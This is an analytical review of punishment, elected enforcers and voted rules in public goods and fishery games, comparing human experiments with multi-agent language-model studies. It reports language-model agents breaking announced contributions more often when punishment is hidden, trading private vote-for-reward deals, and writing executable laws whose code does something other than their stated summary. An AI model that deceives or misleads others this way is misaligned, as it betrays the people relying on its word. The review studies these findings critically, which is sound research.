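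A single enforcer removes one weakness of peer punishment because, unlike a peer punisher, it can't leave the punishing to anyone else. With five agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token returns 0.32 to every agent, so an agent gains 13.6 tokens by free riding. If the enforcer can spend 1 token to take away 3, spending 5 takes away 15, which is enough to deter a free rider. The free rider's contribution then brings the enforcer 6.4 tokens a round, which repays the cost after one round.

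The enforcer can also use this power to benefit a faction. If all five agents contribute, each earns 32 tokens. If the enforcer exempts itself and two allies from contributing but makes the other two contribute, the three earn 32.8 tokens each, before the cost of any fines, and the other two earn 12.8 each. Each member of the faction gains only 0.8 tokens, but together they hold three of the five votes, which is a majority.

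In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let group members transfer their power to punish to one another. Cooperators who did not punish gave their power to members who were willing to, and these groups sustained cooperation where ordinary peer punishment had failed. But *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* reports that giving one member all the power did not raise cooperation when information about contributions was imperfect. In Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni's *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (2015), the success of central punishment depended on how well players could observe contributions and on whether it avoided antisocial punishment.

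### How a poor enforcer stays in office

Suppose agent A is the enforcer and does the job so badly that all five agents free ride and earn 20 tokens. Agents C, D and E would each do it well enough for everyone to earn about 32. A votes for itself, and so does its friend B. The winner needs only a plurality, and a coin toss settles ties. The result depends on how the other three vote:

| Votes of C, D and E | Votes for A | Votes for C | Votes for D | Votes for E | Winner |
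|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| C and D for D, E for itself | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A or D |
| All three for D | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | D |
| C for D, D for E, E for C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |

If each votes for itself, A keeps the job with 40% of the vote, although all five agents would earn more under any of its rivals. A yes-or-no vote on keeping A would remove it by three to two.

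Agent C can raise its expected earnings from 20 tokens to 26 by voting for D, because the resulting tie gives D an even chance of winning. But D and E can reason the same way, and if each of the three switches to a different rival, A wins again. They have to agree on one candidate, which is harder if the enforcer receives a salary. With a salary of 5 tokens, C would earn about 37 as enforcer and 32 under D, so it would prefer that the others vote for C.

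The voters also have to know that A is to blame. If they see only the total contribution, they can't tell an enforcer that fails to punish from one that punishes a free rider who still won't contribute.

### Elected monitors in Uganda

*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) tested whether electing an enforcer affects how much people contribute. The participants were 1,543 members of 50 Ugandan farmers' associations, which sell their members' crops together to get a better price. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) describes the experiment in detail.

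Farmers played in groups of about ten. Each received 10 coins a round, worth about half a day's wages. The experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them equally among the group. Every group played two rounds without punishment. For the next four rounds, some groups continued without punishment, some drew lots for a monitor, and the rest elected one by secret ballot.

The monitor received 10 coins a round but no longer contributed to the pool or shared in it. The monitor saw a list of contributions without names, decided which amounts to punish, and could spend 1 coin to take 3 from a player. The farmers came from several villages and could not talk during the game, so most voters probably knew little about the candidates. They also could not vote again to replace the monitor.

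| | Second round, before any monitor | First round with a monitor | Average of the last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4.0 coins | 4.0 coins | 4.2 coins |
| Monitor drawn by lot | 4.2 coins | 4.7 coins | 4.8 coins |
| Elected monitor | 4.3 coins | 5.1 coins | 5.2 coins |

Over the last four rounds, contributions were 15% higher with a monitor drawn by lot than without one, and 25% higher with an elected monitor. Farmers therefore gave 9% more under an elected monitor than under one drawn by lot, a difference of 0.4 coins out of 10. This difference was significant in a simple comparison of farmers (P = 0.005), but only at the 5% level when Grossman allowed for similarities among farmers from the same association.

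Farmers were randomly chosen to vote, so this comparison avoids the bias that arises when some groups vote for a fine and others reject it.

Selfish players would have behaved differently under either kind of monitor. A farmer gained about 0.8 coins by keeping a coin instead of contributing it, so a selfish farmer would have contributed at most 3 coins to avoid a certain fine of 3. The average contribution was around 5. Monitors lost money on every fine and gained nothing from higher contributions, but they still fined about 2.5 farmers in their first round and 1.5 in their last, mostly those who had given least. Everyone knew who the monitor was, so some monitors may have punished to protect their reputation.

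Grossman attributes the advantage of elected monitors to legitimacy, the sense that people ought to obey an authority they helped choose. Farmers with an elected monitor gave more in the first round, before the monitor had punished anyone. After being fined, farmers raised their next contribution by about 1 coin under an elected monitor, compared with 0.6 coins under a monitor drawn by lot.

It is less likely that the explanation is voters choosing better monitors. Voters favoured men and people who were richer, better educated or born locally, but these characteristics did not predict higher contributions in groups whose monitor was drawn by lot. The elected monitors had also contributed less themselves in the second round, an average of 3.5 coins compared with 5.0 for the monitors drawn by lot.

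Strictness may explain some of the difference. When Grossman compared monitors who faced similar contributions, the lowest contribution that escaped a fine in the first round averaged 4.0 coins under elected monitors and 2.9 under the others. The gap had almost disappeared by the last round. If farmers expected elected monitors to be stricter, they had a selfish reason to give a little more at the start.

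*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) analyses the same project, so it does not independently confirm the result. *Elections and collective action*, a study of actual elections of clan chiefs in Liberia, is less encouraging. It found that electing chiefs did not significantly improve most kinds of collective action and reduced contributions to collective projects. A Liberian chief has many more duties than a monitor in a six-round game, and a real campaign can leave a community divided.

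Repeated elections can also let people correct a bad choice. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected a leader to decide on contributions. They tended to choose prosocial leaders and replace those who failed to bring about full contribution. But sometimes a bare majority used its leader to exploit the other members, like the three-member faction in the example.

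### Language-model managers

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, built a similar institution for language-model agents. Their Hierarchical Game uses the five-agent payoffs above and lasts 20 rounds. One agent, the manager, sees what each agent contributes, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 from the recipient or gives them 3. The punishment budget is enough to deter two complete free riders at once, but not three.

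In the elected version, the agents choose a manager by plurality every five rounds. The incumbent defends its record, and the candidates make speeches and can send private offers to voters. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own earnings. Seyedin and colleagues tested six models in June 2026, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, both of which already had successors.

The main measure needs care because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives 1 token counts as much as one that gives 20. Without a manager or messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100% of the time by this measure but gave only 10 tokens a round. When every agent gives 10, each earns 26 tokens a round, compared with 32 when every agent gives 20.

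The most striking result concerns Grok 3, whose cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. But the agents in the groups with managers could also talk. Messages without a manager had already raised Grok's cooperation to 95%:

| Model | No manager, no messages | No manager, with messages | Manager and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% (4.5% in a second experiment) | 95% | 100% |
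| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Adding a manager to groups that could talk raised Grok's cooperation by only 5 points and made no clear difference to Qwen's. Qwen often broke its promises with or without a manager.

Mixed groups give better evidence that a manager helps. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each with five of the six models. Agents could send messages whether or not they had an elected manager. With a manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every group. Without one, it stayed at 99.5% in the group that excluded Qwen but fell to between 80.5% and 90% in the other five. In groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20. But one Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept cooperating without a manager.

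It is less clear whether managers achieved this by punishing. When a manager oversaw four agents running a different model, cooperation ranged from 91% to 100%, yet the results list no punishments or rewards. The threat of punishment alone may have been enough. However, some rewards may be missing from the record, because the best-performing group reportedly gained 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds, while full contributions could have produced a gain of only 1,200.

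### What the elections changed

In Seyedin and colleagues' study, agents gained about 302 tokens each under fixed managers, 299 under rotating managers and 295 under elected ones, averaged over the six models. These figures don't support as firm a ranking as the paper reports, with fixed managers first, elected managers second and rotating managers last. Only Grok's groups followed that order, and their elected managers beat the rotating ones by one token.

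Incumbent managers almost never lost. Groups made up of one model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, with the office moving between Grok and Claude. If the agents had voted at random, incumbents would have lost about four elections in five. Their wins weren't unanimous, but challengers divided the remaining votes, so incumbents could win by plurality, as A does in the example.

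Seyedin and colleagues regard this as a failure of democracy, but voters in these groups had little reason to want a change. In single-model groups, a rival runs the same model as the incumbent and would probably do the job in much the same way. In mixed groups, nearly everyone was already cooperating. To test whether the agents can remove a bad manager, the researchers would need to install one, such as an agent programmed to punish contributors, and offer voters a clearly better rival. People in Hamman and colleagues' experiment did replace leaders who performed badly.

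### Salaries, private offers and hidden punishment

When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, more models began making private offers. The payoffs make these offers sensible. A manager earns 25 tokens in salary over a five-round term. If it spends 1 token a round rewarding a supporter, the supporter receives 15 tokens and the manager keeps 20 tokens of its salary. Without a salary, keeping the same promise costs the manager 5 tokens, which it can recover only if holding office raises its earnings in some other way.

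| Model | Offers per 100 agent turns, no salary | Offers per 100 agent turns, with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models made offers only when the job paid. Claude and Qwen had made offers even without pay, and Qwen's more than doubled when pay was added. Offers became less frequent when the job instead cost the manager 3 tokens a round.

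Not all of these offers were attempts to buy votes. A program sorted the messages, and Seyedin and colleagues have not checked its categories against human judgement. One of their examples of a deal is Qwen's offer to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same, which could help the whole group. The game told candidates that they could send private deals. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals in which the researchers could trace both a promised vote and a promised reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

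A flat salary at least doesn't reward a manager for each punishment. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and did not benefit from punishing.

The researchers also varied who could see the manager's decisions. In the open version, every agent saw who had lost tokens and the manager's reason. In the hidden version, only the punished agent saw this, and in the anonymous version, the punished agent did not learn who had punished it or why. The researchers counted an agent as deceptive if its contribution differed from the amount it had announced by more than 5 tokens or a quarter of that amount.

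Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises under open punishment. Under anonymous punishment, 2.0% of Claude's promises were deceptive, as were 2.4% of GPT-4o's and 4.3% of Grok's. Gemini's rate rose from 4.2% under open punishment to 7.3% under anonymous punishment and 11.3% under hidden punishment. DeepSeek's rate stayed at zero and Qwen's at about 21%. Secrecy therefore raised deception in four of the six models, mostly by a few percentage points. The description of these runs lists only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen, so it is unclear where the figures for Gemini and DeepSeek came from.

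Differences of a few points between managers or levels of secrecy mean little, because they could be due to chance. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition according to the main text, or two to five according to an appendix, and they report averages without any measure of variation. Two of their experiments include the same condition, with no manager and no messages, but cooperation rates in that condition differed widely between the two. DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time in one experiment and 97% in the other, while Gemini's rate fell from 96% to 55.5%.

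### Elected leaders who cannot punish

Faulkner and colleagues obtained much larger gains from elections in their simulated fishery, AgentElect, even though the leader had no power to punish. In the eight-agent runs with elections, four agents were ordinary voters and four were candidates, whose prompts gave them characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the voters elected one candidate and its policy. After the harvest, only the leader saw what each agent had caught, and it reported to the group, truthfully or not.

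Across all the runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. Compared with groups that had a fixed leader, they caught 16.7% more in total and survived 35.5% longer. Enforced punishment cannot explain these gains, because the winning policy was not binding and nobody could impose a fine. The leader may have helped by proposing a common limit or by reporting what everyone had caught. Agents could also criticise one another in discussion, but were free to ignore the criticism.

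Some of the gain may have come from the candidates' own restraint. Every agent in the groups without leaders had a neutral prompt, whereas groups with elections always included some candidates who were told to care about the group. With GPT-4o and prompts that encouraged honesty, altruistic and prosocial candidates caught about 3 to 5 units per harvest, below the sustainable share of roughly 6, so they left more fish in the lake whether or not they won. A fairer comparison would give the same eight characters to groups that held no election.

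The results for GPT-4o under the honest prompt also show how much depends on the leader:

| Leader | Total catch | Harvests survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than an elected one. A group that appointed one of the four fixed leaders at random would have caught 167 units on average, only about 6% less than with elections. In these runs, elections mainly protected the group from a permanently bad leader.

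The voters usually recognised which candidates to avoid. In groups with one candidate of each character, prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. The voters' task was easier than in the Hierarchical Game, because the candidates had deliberately different characters and set out their policies before each vote. Faulkner and colleagues leave the enforcement of group rules to future work. An experiment could keep the same candidates and voters but let the leader fine agents that exceeded the chosen limit, which would show how much punishment adds to leadership.

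## Language-model agents that vote on binding rules

The elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery could only recommend a limit. A group can also vote directly on a rule, but the rule binds its members only if breaking it has consequences. Suppose the four agents in the running example vote for a 15-token fine for anyone who contributes fewer than 20 tokens. If the program that runs the game deducts the fine, a free rider earns less than it would by contributing. If the rule is only a sentence in each agent's prompt, the free rider keeps its 44 tokens, and the rule affects only agents that tend to follow written instructions. The members could also impose the fine themselves, but each would rather have somebody else pay the cost of punishing.

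A group can therefore lack an effective penalty because nobody proposes one, because the voters reject it, or because nobody carries it out.

### Rules proposed by agents and rules found by search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote and passed themselves with rules that an outside search wrote for them. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens to punish another, and each token spent removed three from the target. Every ten rounds the program eliminated the poorest agent, so an agent that contributed while others kept their tokens risked elimination.

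In the first method, the agents started without rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two changes, and a change passed if more agents voted for it than against it. The agents did not discuss the proposals. In the second method, a language model wrote and revised sets of rules over 30 iterations, and a program tested them in simulated games and kept the best. In both methods, the agents received the rules as text in their prompts.

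The search ended with three rules, which required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token punishing somebody who had given less in the previous round, and announce that they would contribute fully. When the agents voted on rules themselves, they never adopted one that required members to pay for punishment, in ten runs each of this game and two others.

Niranjani and colleagues scored each run as

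0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict.

Productivity is the agents' average wealth as a share of what full contribution would bring over 40 rounds, survival is the share of agents left at the end (always a third), and conflict is the share of tokens spent on punishment. The last two columns below apply this formula to groups that never punish:

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search | If all contribute everything | If nobody contributes |
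|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.600 |

At the original multiplier, the search's rules did best by a wide margin. At 0.75, each contributed token loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if everyone keeps all their tokens. The search had produced its rules for a multiplier of 1.5, and the agents kept contributing 10 tokens because the rules required it. Their score hardly changed, while the other two scores rose above it.

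Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the agents' own rules track the incentives they face. The middle row suggests a different explanation. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, so every group that avoids punishment should score 0.475, but groups without rules scored 0.422. The paper's tables list no conflict in any public goods run, but if these groups spent about 58 of their 1,800 tokens on punishment, that would closely match both the missing wealth and the deduction in their scores. By the same arithmetic, groups with their own rules spent about 11 tokens, and groups with the search's rules spent almost none. At this multiplier, the agents' own rules seem to have helped only by reducing punishment. At 1.5, they also raised contributions from roughly an eighth of the agents' tokens to a third.

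It is also unclear whether the search's rules succeeded because of punishment, the explanation Niranjani and colleagues suggest. The threatened punishment was large enough to make free riding unprofitable, since a lone free rider in a group of six gains 7.5 tokens and would lose 15 if its five groupmates followed the rule. But the agents rarely had to punish anyone, and they may have contributed everything simply because the first rule required it. Running the search's rules without the one about punishment would distinguish between these explanations.

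### Penalties that nothing carried out

In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents' final rules included a penalty, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. (The paper's text gives the figure as roughly half of the runs, but its run-by-run table shows 29.) The claim that agents never proposed punishment therefore holds only for punishment that members pay for and impose themselves. Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. The 29 runs are evidence against this, since those groups passed formal sanctions and left an authority to enforce them.

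No authority enforced the rules, and each agent read them and decided for itself whether to comply. The public goods group that scored highest under its own rules required each player to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth and called for automatic corrections for anyone outside that range, but the program made no corrections. The same group promised relief payments from a communal pool, although the game paid out its whole pool every round.

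The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two methods. The prompt for the search gave the payoffs, described the punishment action, and stated that free riding was best for the individual and full contribution was best for the group. The prompt for proposals included the current rules and a summary of results, but it did not describe the game or list what players could do. An agent given this prompt might well assume that somebody administers the rules. Also, only the public goods game had an action designed for punishment, so only ten of the 30 runs bear directly on the claim.

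Peer punishment might not have helped these groups either. In experiments by Teo and Bin Tareaf, adding it never clearly raised contributions among small models and often lowered them.

### Laws that run as code

A program can carry out a law if the agents write the law as code. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the shared fishery that works this way. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round to survive. If an agent catches less, the program takes the difference from the agent's savings, and if these run out, the agent starves and leaves the game permanently.

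After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove members. The system first runs the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote, and a law with a majority runs automatically every round until they repeal it. When an agent exceeds its catch limit, the program takes back the whole excess by default, so the agent gains nothing from it, though a law can set a lower rate. No agent has to give up resources to punish another.

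Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model in each condition. All five agents in a group used the same model. The table shows how many groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Condition | Five agents need | Lake can supply in the long run | No laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample stock | 35 per round | 50 per round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
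| Tight stock | 35 per round | 32.5 per round | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 35 per round | 28 per round | 0% | 2.5% |

With ample stock, laws raised the number of surviving groups from 21 to 30 out of 40. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine additional groups, since none of its five groups survived without laws and four did with them. The number of surviving Mistral Small 4 groups fell from three to one. Rehm did not test catch limits and transfers separately, so it is unclear which kind of law helped.

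Under fatal scarcity, no catch limit can feed five agents for long, so they have to find resources outside the lake or reduce their number. Four agents need 28 units, exactly what the lake can supply, so removing one early could save the rest. Rehm's measure counts this as a success because it treats members removed by law differently from members who starve. It also counts a group as successful if it removes four of its five members and keeps the last one alive.

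### How agents voted on removing a member

The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three conditions and passed 24.5% of them:

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare and transfers | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the members named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The preview in the third row comes from the trial run. Authors almost always wrote a general criterion into the law, such as the shortest time in the group, rather than a name. The preview then showed voters whom the law would remove immediately, and at this point authors often turned against their own law. Under fatal scarcity, in groups without extended reasoning, they voted for their own law 66% of the time when the preview named only others and 19% of the time when it named them.

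Rehm concludes that agents fail to save the group when they vote, not when they propose laws. But many of the rejected laws would have removed more members than necessary. Of the 118 proposed laws under fatal scarcity that named members, 91 would have removed at least two, although removing one is enough if the group hasn't already overfished the lake. Members that a law would have removed voted for it 6% of the time, and members it would have spared did so only 18% of the time. One of the 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, three of whom, including the law's author, had voted for it. That group was the only one under majority rule and fatal scarcity to reach the end without starvation.

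To find out what made voters accept a removal, Rehm showed all eight models slightly different versions of a law from one of the runs. The law limits catches when the stock falls to a set level and suspends any agent that can't meet its needs. In one version the level was above the current stock, so the preview listed the agent that the law would remove immediately. In the other the level was 10 units, far below the current stock, so the preview listed no effects. Voters approved the first version on 8.3% of ballots and the second on 54.7%.

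Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. Two-thirds of the reasons voters gave for their decision on the second version mentioned the removal. When Rehm showed them the full code instead of a summary, approval fell to 4.2% for immediate removal and 35.4% for delayed removal, so a large gap remained.

A follow-up separated the effect of the name from the effect of the delay:

| Approval | Preview gives no name | Preview gives the name |
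|---|---|---|
| Removal takes effect now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal only if the stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delaying the law affected approval more than naming the agent who would have to go. Naming mattered mainly when the voter was the one named. With the delayed law, naming the voter reduced approval from 53.8% to 15.3%, while naming another agent reduced it only from 56.1% to 50.6%.

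The two versions are different laws, although Rehm treats them as the same law presented in different ways. One removes somebody now, and the other does so only in an emergency that may never come. In the actual runs, groups removed a member after 28 of the 31 laws passed with a named member, but after only 24 of the 66 passed without one. Voters could therefore prefer the delayed version without being misled by the ballot. The delayed version is still a poor remedy, because once the stock has fallen to 10 units, the lake can no longer feed the remaining members.

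The models also voted very differently from one another, which the pooled figures don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and accepted the delayed one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

A few sentences of instruction could change the vote just as much. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, voters accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots. That share rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The first note also endorsed removals and promised that sacrifice would pay off, so Rehm regards the 91% as an upper limit. The prompt determined much of what looked like the agents' own preference, as it did in the game by Huynh and colleagues, where a selfish goal nearly eliminated some models' payments.

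### A single ruler, a treasury and more reasoning

If majority voting stops useful laws from passing, abolishing it should help. Rehm tested this under fatal scarcity by letting one agent enact laws alone, and compared this with two changes that kept the majority vote. One gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, and the other let the models reason at length before they proposed and voted.

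| Under fatal scarcity | Lasted 12 rounds without starvation | Average number of members left |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote with a treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |

(Groups whose lake collapsed count as having no members left.)

The improvement under a single ruler was not statistically significant. All six successes came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two GPT-5.4 versions, no ruler proposed a law that could remove a member, and none of their 15 groups succeeded. Abolishing the vote made no difference for these three models because there were no such laws for a vote to block. Rulers passed slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did (3.27 against 3.73). The program did not allow a law to remove the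 ruler.

The treasury helped because it made removal unnecessary. At the lake's final capacity, five agents are 7 units short each round, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the gap for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, and agents proposed about a third as many removal laws as they did without a treasury. But the agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out, and many groups failed to do so in time. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents proposed no laws in this condition and left the treasury untouched. The successful groups all ran on one of three models.

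Groups with extended reasoning survived at the same rate but in the opposite way, since all 11 successful groups had removed members. The agents passed 62% of proposals, compared with 24% without extended reasoning. Under fatal scarcity, GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no removal laws without extended reasoning and 39 with it, 29 of which passed. Groups therefore failed sometimes because agents voted proposals down and sometimes because agents didn't make them, and more reasoning helped with both problems.

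### When the code does something else

Executable laws remove the doubt about whether anyone will apply a penalty, but they create a new problem, because the code may not do what the voters expect. In the runs, voters saw a one-sentence summary of each law and its immediate effects, not the code. Rehm reproduces several laws in which these differ:

- One law promised to choose members for removal by a fair lottery. The code ranked them by how long they had been active.
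- Another passed by five votes to none, with a preview that showed all five agents staying in the game. One line recalculated everyone's membership each round, and two rounds later it removed four of them.
- A third was supposed to support poor agents from the treasury, but it never subtracted the payments from the treasury's balance. No agent was poor enough to trigger it during the trial run, so it passed the check. Whenever it did apply later, the program cancelled the payments because they would have created resources from nothing.

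The last law was as ineffective as the penalties that Niranjani and colleagues' agents passed, even though a program ran it as written every round. A trial on the current state can't reveal such mistakes if the law concerns a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Testing each law on several imagined states, including a nearly empty lake, would show voters more of what they were approving.

### A voted limit that members enforce

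Gupta and colleagues left enforcement to individual agents. In the version with simulated imitators, the median proposal sets the limit on catches. Each agent then picks another at random, inspects it with some probability, and may punish it if it has caught more than the limit.

The vote therefore determines what counts as an offence, while the members' habits determine how often offenders are punished. With ten agents who always inspect and punish half of the offences they find, an offender has about a 40% chance of punishment. A fine of 10 units then takes 4 units from the offender on average, so overfishing by more than 4 units is still profitable in that round. Punishers lose nothing by punishing in the simulation, which removes the temptation to leave punishment to others. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster.

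Imitation can also change the rule itself. An agent that copies a higher earner adopts its fishing effort, its readiness to inspect and its preferred limit. If overfishers earn more for a while, their preferred limits spread and enter the next round of proposals. This can raise the median proposal, so that the group loosens its limit through the normal vote.

Language-model agents followed the same steps in natural language. They proposed policies, voted on them and read the winning policy in their next prompt. After seeing what others had done and earned, each agent then chose how much effort to put into fishing and whether to punish another agent. No program compared catches with the policy, so each agent judged for itself what counted as a violation.

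Gupta and colleagues compared seven models over at most 50 rounds, in one lake where fish stocks recovered quickly and another where they recovered slowly. A run ended early if the fish ran out or an agent starved. In the fast-recovering lake, DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced, usually lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models did better in this lake when their initial instructions were selfish, because agents told to protect the lake sometimes fished too little to feed themselves. In the slow-recovering lake, smaller models failed early whatever their instructions, while larger ones lasted longer with altruistic instructions.

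To see whether the vote mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed it, or the information about others' success, or both. Across DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, groups survived for these average numbers of rounds (the first figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0):

| Version | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote and social learning | About 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
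| Neither | 16.2 |

Voting helped more than social learning did. Groups with selfish instructions lasted 38 rounds when they voted without seeing which members had done best. Perhaps the most successful members of such groups were the ones who overfished. The benefit of voting alone also depended on the model, as GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds and those of the other two models lasted 32.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of punishment, so they can't show whether the voted policies needed it. Punishment could even shorten a run, because a fine that pushed an agent's balance below zero killed the agent and ended the game for everyone. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, includes a task that makes the gap between voting and enforcement easier to measure. Five players vote on a minimum contribution and on whether each token spent on punishment will remove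 0, 1 or 2 tokens from its target. Each player then decides how much to contribute and whether to punish. A majority can disable punishment by choosing 0, but it can't make anyone punish.

The policies that Gupta and colleagues' agents adopted became more ambitious over time. The DeepSeek-R1 agents first recommended maximum effort, then lowered the recommendation to 0.6 by round 10. By round 40 they were asking members to pay part of their earnings into a common pool, and by round 50 they had voted for a strict range of effort with penalties. The simulation had no common pool, and its only penalty was a fixed deduction that one villager could impose on another.

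## How punishment institutions are misused, repealed or abandoned

A group that can vote an enforcer in can usually vote it out again. In the running example, each agent earns 30 tokens a round with the enforcer. Without it, the agents earn an average of 20 + 0.6x, where x is their average contribution. A voter that expects to earn the average therefore keeps the enforcer as long as

30 > 20 + 0.6x,

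which means as long as it expects contributions below about 16.7 tokens. A voter that plans to free ride needs less confidence in the others. If each of the other three gives y tokens, it earns 20 + 1.2y, so it votes for repeal once it expects more than about 8.3 tokens from each of them.

### How success can lead to repeal

When an enforcer is effective, members can easily believe that others would contribute without it. Once everybody contributes 20 tokens, nobody is fined, and members see only full contributions and a fee. They can't tell who would contribute anyway and who contributes only for fear of the fine. A voter that believes more than five-sixths of the contributions come from goodwill will vote against the enforcer to save the fee.

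Suppose the group repeals the rule and contributions fall by half a token a round, roughly the average decline in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's games. Members earn 32 tokens in the first round and more than 30 in each round until the eighth, when contributions drop to 16.5. If they then bring the enforcer back and contributions recover at once, the same reasoning can lead them to repeal the rule again.

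Members can gain from this cycle, and lose only if they react late. They average 31.1 tokens over the seven good rounds, more than they would have earned with a permanent enforcer. After 14 rounds they have roughly broken even, and by round 41, when contributions reach zero, their average has fallen to 26.

All of this is derived from the payoffs, and no experiment seems to have tested the whole cycle. A test would need an effective enforcer, a fee large enough that voters would want to save it, and many votes. Kamei and Tabero's groups voted repeatedly, but those made up of individuals often had no effective fine to become complacent about. In the experiment by Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, people who could vote repeatedly moved towards sanctions over time, which is some evidence against the cycle.

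### Nine groups that repealed a fine

*Why feed the Leviathan?* (Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero, 2006) tests the first step of the cycle directly. The experiment put 120 students in Barcelona into groups of five and gave each student 10 units per round. If a group's contributions reached 31 units, every member received 12. If they fell short, contributors lost what they had given. Some groups started with a scheme that took 6 units from anyone who gave fewer than 6 and charged every member 3 units a round. After seven rounds, nine of these groups voted by majority on whether to keep the scheme, and in nine others it ended automatically.

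The good was worth 12 units and the scheme cost 3, so members who kept contributing as before would gain from repeal if their success rate fell by less than 25 percentage points. All nine groups voted for repeal, with votes ranging from 5–0 to 3–2.

| | Reached 31 units, rounds 1–7 | Earnings, rounds 1–7 | Reached 31 units, rounds 8–14 | Earnings, rounds 8–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted to end the scheme | 83% | 10.5 | 29% | 9.5 |
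| Scheme ended automatically | 89% | 11.0 | 65% | 12.1 |
| Never had the scheme | 7% | 7.9 | 0% | 8.8 |

(These figures follow from the paper's round-by-round contributions, and the earnings leave out individual fines. The paper's own summary gives 87% and 48% for the groups that voted, which doesn't match those contributions.)

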